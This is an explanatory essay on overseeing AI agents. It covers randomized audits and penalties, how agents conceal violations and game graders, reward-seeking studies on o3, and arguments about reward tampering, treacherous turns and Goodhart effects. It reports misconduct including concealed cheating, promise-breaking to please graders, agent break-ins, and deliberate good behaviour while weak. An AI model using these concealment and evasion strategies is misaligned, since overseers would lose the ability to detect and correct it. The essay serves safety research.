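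The agent in this experiment argued honestly for a reasonable option, so it didn't deceive anybody into accepting bad work. But the result matters for random checks, because an overseer who works alongside the agent may repeat the agent's opinions as her own judgement, and checking a larger sample wouldn't prevent this.

Yudkowsky (2015), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different objection in a discussion of systems that act on predictions of a human's answers. A person may answer the hundredth question differently if they haven't gone through the previous 99. If the harm comes from a series of payments that each look acceptable alone, the accountant might approve a £900 payment in her sample that she would have stopped if she had seen the 99 similar payments before it.

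Random checks do little to stop a single disastrous decision. If an overseer checks a random 3% of the agent's decisions, one that would ruin the company has a 97% chance of going through unchecked. Random checks can reliably prevent such a decision only by giving the agent a reason not to make it.

### Large penalties for rare detection

The economics of law enforcement offers a way to give the agent that reason. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from a standard result that they credit to the economist Gary Becker (1968). Suppose an agent would gain g from a violation, the overseer detects it with probability p, and the penalty is s. The violation doesn't pay if

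p × s ≥ g.

If an agent gains 10 by misbehaving and has a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be at least 1,000 to deter it. Halving the number of checks is harmless as long as the penalty doubles.

Saunders based a proposal for informed oversight on this principle, which he traced to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789. The proposal, *improbable oversight*, needs a method with some chance, however small, of exposing a forbidden action. When the method exposes one, the agent receives a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, so any action the agent knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward.

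For the essay, B checks 50 random books and penalises A if one of them is the source. With a penalty of P, copying earns A an average of 0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × P, which is negative when P exceeds 1,791. B still knows almost nothing about the library, but a penalty this large deters A, which knows where the text came from.

The right penalty depends on how A cheats. Suppose A blends two books so skilfully that B would notice only if she had both in front of her. A random set of 50 books contains both about once in 41,000 tries, so the penalty has to exceed roughly 367,000. Saunders's method requires designers to describe in advance a collection of evidence that always includes something that could expose the agent. This is hard to do for frauds that nobody has thought of yet, though it is easy when the evidence is a list of library books.

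The agent also has to understand the penalty before receiving one. Saunders assumed that it would model the new reward correctly. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns about penalties by receiving them, and if it copied a hundred essays, there would be a 61% chance that B caught none of them. In that case, the learning algorithm would have rewarded copying a hundred times. An agent that can read the rules and work out the expected value might behave well from the start.

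Saunders also found that large penalties distort the choices of an honest agent that is unsure whether it is breaking a rule. A may write an original essay on Shakespeare and still worry that it resembles books it has never read. Suppose the essay is worth 10, and there is a 10% chance that 20 library books make much the same argument. If they do, B has about a 9.5% chance of finding at least one. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.095 × 1,791, or about 17, so A writes about an obscure blog post instead, even if hardly anyone wants to read it.

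An uncertain agent has a second bad incentive to choose actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. Saunders would rather have it minimize the chance that it is doing something forbidden. He proposed basing the penalty on the actual chance of detection in each case. When 20 books would expose the essay, the penalty should be smaller because detection is more likely. Designers usually won't know this probability, but they can use a low estimate. The penalty is then larger than necessary, which still deters known violations but leaves some of the excessive caution.

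He thought the method might also deter an agent from escaping its confinement or disconnecting its off switch. The overseer would shut the agent down at a random time, examine its memory and impose a very large penalty if she found it was planning to do either or hiding information. For this to work, the agent would have to start out transparent, and the overseer would have to be able to detect any attempt by the agent to become less transparent.

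### When rare audits work

Human institutions can't go very far in replacing frequent checks with larger penalties. A clerk can't pay a fine of a million pounds, and nobody would accept a job that carried even a small risk of one. Gans and Holden point out that these limits don't apply in the same way to an AI agent, because the developer writes its training objective and can set the penalty at any size. However, the agent may be able to alter the evidence that the checks rely on.

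In one model, the agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one, and decides how much effort to put into concealment. In this model, rare random audits make the authorized action the best choice for every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it. The agent must be unable to learn whether an audit is coming before it acts. The developer must be able to raise the penalty beyond the loss of the reward for the task.

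The importance of the evidence is clear from a small extension of Becker's formula. Let α be the probability of an audit and s the penalty. Each way of concealing a violation costs the agent c and leaves a probability d that an audit will still find it. The violation doesn't pay if

α × s ≥ (g − c) / d.

The agent will choose the method of concealment that benefits it most, so α × s must be at least the highest value of the right-hand side. Gans and Holden call this value the deterrence threshold. The figures below are invented and use a gain of 10 and an audit rate of 1%.

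| What happens to the evidence | Cost to the agent (c) | Chance that an audit finds it (d) | (g − c) / d | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays as it was | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| The agent partly hides it | 4 | 0.1 | 60 | 6,000 |
| The agent erases it | 7 | 0 | infinite | no penalty is enough |

If an agent gains more from a violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, no penalty and no number of audits will deter every type of agent. An audit that can't find anything never leads to a penalty, however large the penalty would be. The designers then have to improve the evidence, make the agent lose more by erasing it than it gains from the violation, remove some ways of erasing it, or reduce the gain. It may be hard to impose such a loss, because an AI agent can do the work on the developer's computers and may lose nothing itself.

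If the agent can find out whether an audit is coming, the developer has to audit above a minimum rate to deter it. Suppose finding out reduces the agent's net gain by m, and the agent commits the violation only when no audit is coming. Its average net gain is then (1 − α) × g − m, which doesn't include the penalty because the agent never risks it. With g = 10 and m = 2, the developer has to audit at least 80% of the time to remove the gain. Rare audits with huge penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that can find out about them in advance. Christiano's draw avoids this problem if it really does happen after the agent decides, because the agent then has nothing to discover beforehand.

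The condition about the size of penalties fails in many ordinary training set-ups, where an agent caught cheating loses only the credit for the task. If a task is worth 10 and has no legitimate solution, an honest agent stops and gets 0. An agent that cheats gets 10 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of detection, so cheating scores higher unless detection is certain. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping. If the overseer detects 30% of the cheating, a credit of 7 makes stopping as good as cheating. If she detects 1%, the credit has to be 9.9, and an agent that gets almost full marks for giving up has little reason to attempt hard tasks.

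They applied their conditions to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents and concluded that the evidence had remained reliable, but that the penalty was too small and OpenAI had settled on the grader in advance.

More auditing can also make audit results misleading. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation, loses 100 if caught, and can give up 3 to cut the chance that an audit finds the violation from 100% to 20%. If the overseer audits 2% of the time, the agent expects to lose only 2 by acting openly, so it doesn't hide and the overseer catches 2% of violations. At an audit rate of 5%, the agent expects to lose 5 by acting openly but 4 by hiding (the 3 it gives up plus an expected penalty of 1), so it hides and the overseer catches only 1%. The agent still breaks the rules every time, but the overseer catches half as many violations with more than twice as many audits. To stop the violations,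 the overseer would have to audit 35% of the time. Gans and Holden prove that the catch rate can fall in this way among agents that continue to violate, and that the harm to other people can rise.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a similar result for an agent in training. In its model, a monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K, and detected cheating loses its reward of 1. Concealed cheating is better for the agent than open cheating whenever d_O − d_K is greater than the cost of concealment. On tasks that the agent is confident it can solve, the penalty can restore honest work. On impossible tasks, the agent switches from open to concealed cheating unless the monitor catches nearly all concealed cheating. This switch may be slow if concealed cheating is rare at first, so the penalty can seem to have worked.

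In his model, large fines also have a limited effect because monitors make mistakes. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of concealed cheating and 1% of honest work, and that concealed cheating earns 0.9 on average before any fine. The fine deters cheating only through the difference of four percentage points between those rates, so it has to exceed 0.9 / 0.04, or 22.5 times the reward. If the monitor also flagged 5% of honest work, no fine would be large enough. The developer can't calculate the right fine from the monitor's flags alone, because they don't show how much concealed cheating it misses.

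Hochberg found two alternatives that do not necessarily encourage the agent to conceal cheating. Developers can remove the reward for all cheating, for example by repairing the flaw that makes it possible, but they can repair only the flaws they know about. They can also reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible, check some of the reports, and give no reward for those found to be false. This reward has to be worth more to the agent than concealed cheating, and the checks discourage the agent from reporting that a task is impossible when it could have solved it.

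All of these calculations assume that a penalty matters to the agent. Gans and Holden note that a nominal sanction may not change how an AI agent ranks its actions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) gives an example from a simulated society of AI agents. In one study, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

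## Why an agent would exploit a flaw it finds

An agent that can exploit a flaw won't necessarily do so. It might if it wants reward, if it wants something else and its overseers are in the way, or if training has reinforced a habit that happens to use the flaw.

### Three explanations for the same act

Suppose the bookkeeping agent overwrites the accountant's stored ratings so that every month gets a 1. It may want high ratings. Or it may want the company to hold as much cash as possible, and overwrite the ratings because low ones would lead to retraining that changed this aim. It could also overwrite them without having any aim that involves the ratings. Early in training, it might have accidentally saved a file in the wrong folder, which replaced a 0 with a 1 and earned it a reward. The learning algorithm would then have made it more likely to save files there.

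The log would show the same commands in each case, but the agents would behave differently if the engineers moved the ratings to another computer. An agent that wants high ratings would have a reason to look for a way into that computer. So would an agent that wants the company to hoard cash, but only while the ratings could still lead to retraining. An agent with the habit would keep saving files in the old folder until further training removed the habit.

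Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates what an agent does from why it does it. *Reward hacking* means taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that earn a high reward, which is close to what Leike and colleagues called reward gaming. *Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and then acting on it. A well-known game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it couldn't seek reward because it had no concept of it. Conversely, a model might notice that it could rig the tests for its code, but write honest code because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. That model is seeking reward, even though its overseer would find nothing wrong with its behaviour.

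A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about how training selects ways of thinking, imagines an AI health coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the coach's goal is reward, it may take control of its reward signal and set it to its maximum. If its goal is the measurements themselves, it may force the user to exercise forever and stop him from switching it off. The second coach still has to defeat the oversight system, even though it isn't pursuing the reward signal.

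### The argument that an advanced agent would take control of its reward

Everitt and Hutter showed when a reward-maximising agent gains by tampering. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) tried to explain why an advanced agent would seek control of its reward. They analysed an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward when something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

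The bookkeeping agent could explain its past rewards in two ways. Perhaps it earns 1 when the books are right, or perhaps it earns 1 when the stored rating is 1. If both explanations predicted every reward so far, then by Bayes' rule

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × 1,

so a perfect record of honest work doesn't make the intended explanation any more likely compared with the other one. Mistakes make matters worse. If the software once stored a 1 after the accountant had entered a 0, the agent received the 1, as only the second explanation predicted.

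The agent could settle the question by changing one stored rating and seeing what reward it gets. It would receive the changed rating as its reward, because the reward program reads the stored value. Even if the accountant noticed and was furious, the agent would learn how much her anger mattered only from later rewards, which are also stored ratings. Cohen and colleagues concluded that no observation can refute the idea that the goal is the reward itself.

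Such a test can be worthwhile even if the agent doubts that it will succeed. Suppose the agent has 1,000 decisions left, earns 0.7 on average for honest work, and sees only a 1% chance that the stored rating is what counts. The test uses up one decision, so the agent loses at most 0.7. If the test succeeds, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.7 on each of the other 999 decisions, a gain of about 300. A 1% chance of gaining 300 is worth 3, which is more than 0.7, so the agent runs the test. It would do so for any chance above about 0.23%, unless it expected a penalty for being caught.

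After a successful test, the agent would have a reason to protect its new source of reward from anyone who might repair the system, and more resources would help it do so more securely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that the three researchers concluded a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

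The full argument needs several premises, most of which concern what the agent is able to do.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The agent plans its actions to achieve a goal, and learns what the goal is from its rewards. | Goals |
| It can think of explanations for its rewards at least as well as a person can. | Ability |
| It has no strong bias towards the explanation its designers had in mind. | Interpretation of past reward |
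| It recognises when an experiment is worth the cost, and acts accordingly. | Ability |
| It can test the explanations cheaply. | Ability and access |
| An agent with enough possible actions has some way to take control of its reward. | Ability and access |
| It can beat the people who try to stop it. | Ability |

The ability premises become more plausible as agents improve. The earlier point that something physical has to compute the reward also supports the premise that some way to take control exists. But greater ability doesn't obviously make an agent treat its rewards as evidence about a goal, or leave it open to the wrong explanation of them. Most of the dispute concerns these last two premises.

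### Turner's objection

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that reward shapes an agent but does not generally become its goal. Turner defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He reasoned from what the learning algorithm does with a reward, which is to make similar actions more likely in similar situations, whereas Cohen and colleagues imagined an agent that reads its rewards as information about what to pursue.

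In Turner's example, a person rewards an AI by pressing a button when it puts trash in a can. While putting the trash away, the AI is probably processing information about the trash, the can and its own movements, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. The AI may later discover that the button causes these changes in its tendencies. But it has never earned a reward for acting on thoughts about the button, so Turner saw no reason why it would want to press the button itself. It would also foresee that doing so would turn it into an agent that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor, which an agent that cares about clearing up trash would want to avoid.

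Turner rejected the common counterargument that, because training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it should produce agents that want reward. He replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main aim.

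Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with a policy that maximizes reward. Turner argued that these theorems don't apply to an agent in the real world, because they require it to explore far more than it safely could. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent that explores sensibly may therefore never try seizing its reward, just as a person may never try a drug they would have found extremely rewarding.

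In a note added in 2023, Turner restricted the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from rewards without using a model of the world to plan. He accepted that AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes expected reward, would kill its operators and take control of its reward, but he didn't think this was relevant to real systems. He also expected intelligent agents to have some weaker desire for reward alongside their main aims.

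### How far the objection reaches

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question another user posted in response, records an argument between Turner and the pseudonymous writer gwern. Gwern held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithm matters because some agents predict how much reward each plan would bring and choose the plan with the highest total. Such an agent aims at predicted reward in every decision, however it came to be built that way. The more an agent works like this, the better the argument by Cohen and colleagues fits it.

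A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. This complicates Turner's question of why an early agent would think "this will lead to reward" any more than "this will lead to the wall being blue". Nothing in a network trained from scratch would initially favour either thought. Turner acknowledged that he hadn't analysed how starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial conditions.

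Turner's objection also does little to rule out an agent that subverts oversight because it obstructs a goal other than reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked in a footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent training from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. He called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Turner's own argument supports this, because an agent that avoids pressing the button to keep its present values has the same reason to stop anyone else from using the button to change them. The agent that wants its company to hoard cash has no use for a rating of 1, but it still has reason to control how a rating of 0 is used to train it.

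### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what developers intend, a model that wants to please the grader behaves just like one that wants to follow the developers' intentions. This debate therefore relied for years mostly on examples and thought experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misaligned AI, changed what a model believed its grader wanted and measured how much the model's behaviour changed.

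The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that treated the claim as true, because a model given the claim in its instructions might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. They began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list in the programming language Python with a compact expression or a loop. One copy of the model was trained on documents in which the grader preferred the compact style and users preferred loops. For another copy, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the model couldn't just imitate AI systems it had read about.

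The researchers included both parties because, in early trials, a model told what one party wanted often assumed that the others wanted the same. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, decided that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. When the documents gave the parties opposite preferences, the model couldn't please both.

If f is one of the two styles and R is the share of programs that use it, the measure of reward-seeking is

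Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't),

where logit R is the natural logarithm of R / (1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model leans towards the grader. The logarithm makes it possible to compare styles that a model already uses nearly always or hardly ever, where the share itself has little room to move.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions favoured the grader more. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against EU law, the gap changed much less. This makes it less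 likely that the later versions were just more responsive to any document they had read.

Another test made the AI choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things. The last column, Δ for breaking the promise, is calculated from the percentages.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
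|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time, even though the same documents said the leadership preferred completion. Its honesty seems to have depended largely on what it thought would be rewarded.

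These results bear on the premise about interpretation, because a model with a strong bias towards what its developers intended would have sided with the leadership when it conflicted with the grader, and the late version sided with the grader. They also give some support to the premise that an agent pursues a goal it has inferred from reward, since the model acted on its beliefs about the grader in tasks the documents hadn't described. But the model had no opportunity to take over the grader, so the results don't test the premises about ability.

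They are also hard to explain by a fixed habit, such as always finishing the task, because that habit should have persisted when the model's beliefs changed. A more general habit of working out what the grader wants and doing it would explain them. Training could have built this habit in the way Turner described, if the model sometimes thought about its grader and earned more reward when it did. So his account of what reward does to a network may be correct, even if he underestimated how often training would produce an agent that cares about reward.

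Højmark and colleagues acknowledged that their measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to avoid being modified. Both change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change. Their behaviour would differ if the grader lost its power over them, since the second model would then have no reason to please it.

Most of the tests also don't meet Turner's definition, because they don't offer a reward for leaving the task undone. One transcript comes closer to meeting it. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model explicitly disregarded the request to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it shows only that such behaviour occurs.

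The versions of o3 had no safety training, and much stronger models have since replaced o3. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on a more recent model, Claude Fable 5. The model tracked how easy each training environment was to exploit and reasoned about graders without mentioning them. When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation was helping to produce the behaviour.

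In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Its training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the original result may depend on something particular to o3.

Meinke, who worked on the o3 experiment, thinks that current models have nevertheless converged on reward-seeking. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face. Training had surely never rewarded the agents for breaking into that company, so he thinks they worked out how to do it in pursuit of a high score, rather than repeating actions that had earned a reward before.

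### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking grows during training, something about the training must favour it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a useful description of this process. A *cognitive pattern* is a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, and selection increases or reduces each pattern's influence. One pattern could be "pick up trash when you see it", and another could be "work out what the grader wants".

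Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent reasons about its grader. If those attempts earn s on average and the others earn l, the average reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l.

Raising p by a small amount changes this average by (s − l) times that amount. Training therefore tends to make reasoning about the grader more common when s is greater than l. But l rises as the agent gets better at the task itself, so the advantage may disappear before such reasoning becomes common.

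The variety of tasks affects whether an agent first learns habits that work on only one kind of task or learns to work out what the grader wants. Suppose a developer has a budget of 100,000 attempts. If they are all at one kind of task, the agent has 100,000 chances to perfect a habit that works only there. If the developer spreads them evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, the agent has only 100 chances to perfect each such habit. Working out what the grader wants could be useful in all 100,000 attempts in either case.

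*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model where practice on one task partly carries over to others. The model assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. Under these assumptions, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied training must be, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

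The author warned against taking the model's details seriously. The model divides all attempts into those that seek reward and those that don't, and it assumes that getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't help an agent that does think about it. A commenter added that varied training should favour any skill that is useful across many tasks, including skills like arithmetic that aren't reward-seeking. Such training could just as well produce an agent that is good at reasoning and cares about the tasks.

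Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) replaces such informal arguments with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers checked it in several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

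Turner had acknowledged a similar possibility in 2022. He wrote that if an agent trains on mazes and sonnets, both tasks may reinforce thoughts about reward, while each reinforces its own specialized skills only in a narrow range of situations. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one of the motives that could lead an agent to do them. The prediction by van der Weij and colleagues makes the premise about goals more plausible for agents with broad training. It also bears on the premise about interpretation, because the grader's approval is one of the few things very different tasks share. The prediction has no bearing on whether an agent could seize its reward or defeat people who tried to stop it.

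The prediction also casts doubt on a standard remedy, which is to add training tasks that penalise the unwanted goal. If an agent has learned to go to red objects, developers can add tasks where the goal is blue, and the agent will lose reward until it changes. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against a reward-seeker, which can work out what each new grader rewards and do it for full reward. If variety also favours reward-seeking, the extra tasks could strengthen the motive that the developers were trying to remove.

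## Why the failure is expected only from a strong reasoner

An agent can have every reason to subvert its overseer and still behave honestly for years because it hasn't found a way to subvert it. In Dai's story, he served the alien well until it made him smarter than itself.

Arbital's *Context disaster* gives Yudkowsky's account of why this might happen. A *context change* occurs when an AI goes from doing good to doing harm because it has become more capable. If you draw a thousand balls at random from a barrel and they are all white, you can be confident that nearly all the balls left in it are white, but you have no such guarantee about the barrel next to it. An agent under test and the stronger agent it later becomes are like two barrels. They may still be alike, so Yudkowsky needed particular reasons to expect a difference, beyond the general point that the future may not resemble the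 past.

He gave three reasons to expect the failure only from a strong reasoner. A stronger agent has more options, and the one that best serves its aims may be terrible for people. The agent may also have behaved well on purpose while it was weaker, intending to stop once nobody could correct it. Or some part of it may work differently when it does more computation.

### More options under the same rule

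Suppose U measures what the bookkeeping agent pursues and V measures what people value, with V = 0 if nobody runs the agent. Suppose also that the agent always takes the option with the highest U. The figures are invented.

| Option | U | V | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile the main account | 5 | 5 | Weak and strong agents |
| Reconcile every account | 8 | 7 | Weak and strong agents |
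| Take over the program that stores the ratings | 100 | −50 | Strong agents only |

The weak agent compares 5 with 8 and reconciles every account, which leaves people better off by 7. The strong agent also considers the option worth 100, so it takes over the program, which leaves people worse off by 50. Both agents follow the same rule, so the strong one wasn't given a new aim and the weak one wasn't hiding anything. An engineer who knew only the first two options would see that the option with more U also had more V, and might reasonably conclude that the agent wanted what people want.

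Testing would support that conclusion. If the weak agent failed in 0.3% of trials, it would have only about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without failing. After 1,000 clean trials, the accountant can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. She is right, because the weak agent never fails, but the strong agent fails every time. A million clean trials with the weak agent would lower the limit to 0.0003%, and that limit would still apply only to the weak agent.

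Arbital states the conditions semi-formally. Let Π₁ be the agent's *option set* at time t, meaning the policies it can think of and carry out, and let Π₂ be its wider option set at a later time u. Let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ that the agent expects to yield the most U at time t, and π₂ the corresponding policy in Π₂ at time u. If E_H is what the human overseers expect and E_A is what the agent expects, the wider option set causes the failure when

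E_H,t[V | π₁] > 0,

E_A,t[V | π₁] > 0,

E_A,u[V | π₂] < 0.

Both the people and the agent expect the early policy to do more good than harm. If the accountant asked the weak agent whether its plans were good for the company, an honest answer would be yes. The harm appears only in the third line, when the agent chooses from the larger set.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that pursues smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. A stronger version could give them heroin, stretch their mouths with steel fingers, or fill the galaxies with molecular smiley faces. He based the example on an early published proposal to teach an AI its goal by showing it pictures of smiling people.

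An agent that considers more options is also more likely to find one whose score is too high. Suppose the agent picks the option with the highest score, and one option in 10,000 is a loophole that scores higher than any honest option. An agent that considers 10 options has a 0.1% chance of finding a loophole. One that considers 1,000 has a chance of about 10%, and one that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one. Choosing the highest score therefore tends to select options whose scores are too high, which Arbital calls Goodhart's Curse. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

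*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) discusses recent mathematical work on when this makes further optimisation harmful. That work concerns how developers select a trained model, but the reasoning also applies to an agent selecting an option. The error ξ = U − V is 0 and 1 for the weak agent's two options and 150 for the third. Whether further optimisation helps depends on how common extreme values of ξ are compared with extreme values of V. Incomes have heavy tails because extreme values are relatively common, while heights have thin tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. If V has the heavier tail, a very high score usually means a very good option, and further optimisation still helps. If ξ has the heavier tail, a very high score increasingly means a very large error, and further optimisation may be useless or, in the worst cases, make V fall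 without limit.

Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the errors can grow in any direction that the objective leaves out. They also argue that nobody can calculate the breaking point in advance, because nobody has the mathematical description of V that the calculation requires. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation on principle. The underlying results cover only certain families of probability distributions, so "plausible default" is a judgement about which family the real world resembles. The argument does not require the agent to deceive anyone.

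The way engineers fix flaws is another reason to expect late failures. Suppose an oversight system starts with ten flaws, and a weak agent stumbles into six of them during testing. The engineers repair those six, leaving the four that take more ability to find. The repairs may not last either, since a patch often blocks one way of satisfying an unwanted preference without changing the preference. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI learns that it can make people smile by tickling them, and the programmers forbid tickling. The AI still has the preference for smiles, and later thinks of using heroin to produce them.

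An AI's options can also grow without any improvement in its reasoning. When the company let the bookkeeping agent make payments, the agent became able to shift money between accounts at the end of the month, though it reasoned no better than before. Arbital includes such cases, along with an AI's release from a confined environment. "Only from a strong reasoner" is therefore a little too narrow, and a company that retests after every upgrade but not after every change in permissions could miss the failure.

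When Dai mentioned subverting the system through a flaw, Christiano replied that he had discussed the instance that worried him most as "problem (1)" in another post. This was probably Arbital's *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, because its first three problems match what he said about them in the thread. The first is that training encourages the AI to look for the answer with the highest possible score, which may not be a good answer. The AI might exploit the evaluator's biases, threaten her with retaliation for a low rating, or seize the reward channel by breaking into a computer. He thought the problem became more serious when people judge actions by waiting to see how they turn out, but that it could arise even if they only read written arguments. All of these tricks take skill, so for an agent without it, the best way to get a high score may be to give a good answer.

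### An agent that waits

A strong agent may discover the third option before using that option is safe. Suppose an attempt to take over the ratings program has a 1% chance of success and yields nothing if it fails. The attempt is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the agent, while reconciling every account is worth 8, so the agent reconciles the accounts. It would attempt the takeover once the chance of success passed 8%, or a somewhat higher figure if the accountant would retrain it after a failure. Until then, its record is identical to that of an agent that has never thought of taking over the program, or one that has thought of it but would never do it.

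Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* named this a *treacherous turn*. The agent behaves well deliberately while it is weak and stops once people can no longer prevent it from pursuing its own aims. In the semi-formal version, one sign changes:

E_H,t[V | π₁] > 0,

E_A,t[V | π₁] < 0,

E_A,u[V | π₂] < 0.

The early policy π₁ is now a long plan to keep good books for the time being and take over later. The people expect the policy to turn out well, but the agent knows it won't. Arbital also gives a more detailed version that separates the value produced before time u, which the agent expects to be positive, from the value over all time, which it expects to be negative. The accountant is therefore right about the agent's work so far but wrong about what comes next.

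The AI that wants smiles reaches this stage after the ban on tickling. It has learned about heroin from Wikipedia, and it remembers that the programmers changed its goals last time. It concludes that they would do so again if they saw its plan, and that it could produce far more of what it wants if it kept its present goals. So it gives nobody heroin and acts in whatever way it thinks will most reassure the programmers.

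A treacherous turn takes a good deal of ability, because the agent has to know that it has overseers, predict what would alarm them, understand that they can change it, and plan beyond the period in which they are watching. An agent without these abilities can't carry one out, whatever its aims, so failure by this mechanism should also come late.

An agent might learn to cheat before it learns to hide its cheating. Yudkowsky imagined an AI drawing smiling faces with a marker, which would give its programmers an early sign that it wanted the wrong thing, if they didn't dismiss it as cute. If overseers get no warning, either the agent learned to model them before it found its first noticeable trick, or they saw the trick and misread it. The order in which an agent acquires these abilities probably depends on its training. An agent that learns first from human writing may know a lot about what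 makes employers suspicious before it knows enough accounting to cheat them.

### Flaws that depend on a belief

Some flaws take skill to exploit, such as a security hole in a ratings program that only an expert could use to break in. Others take no new skill. The agent could always have carried out the harmful action, but it had no reason to until it came to believe something new.

Suppose the designers want an agent to do what its programmers really meant. The agent needs to know who the programmers are, so the designers define them as the most probable cause of the keystrokes at a certain console. This works while the agent assumes the keystrokes come from the people who appear to be typing. A more intelligent agent considers more explanations. It may realise that a distant superintelligence would have a reason to simulate many copies of agents like it, which would make that superintelligence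 the most probable cause of the keystrokes. The agent would then serve the superintelligence instead of its programmers, even though nobody had tampered with the console and the agent had followed its definition exactly.

This is a design flaw. The plan identifies the overseer by a description, and the agent's beliefs determine whom the description fits. The agent doesn't have to break into anything or want anything new, and it may sincerely think it is doing what its programmers want.

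A small suspicion can grow into a near certainty, depending on how the agent reasons. In Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, an agent decides whether to run a program that would simulate N copies of it with exactly the same input. Let q be the probability that the program runs. The agent might count copies of itself. It expects qN inside simulations and one outside, so its chance of being simulated is

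qN / (qN + 1).

If q is 1% and N is 10,000, the agent's chance of being simulated is 100/101, or about 99%. The agent might instead reason that it could be simulated only if the program runs, in which case its chance would be N/(N + 1). Multiplying by q gives qN/(N + 1), or about 1%. No observation of the world would tell the agent which method to use. The lower figure may not be safe either, because the agent's own inclination to run the program raises q. Arbital concludes that with enough copies, an agent using either method would probably run it.

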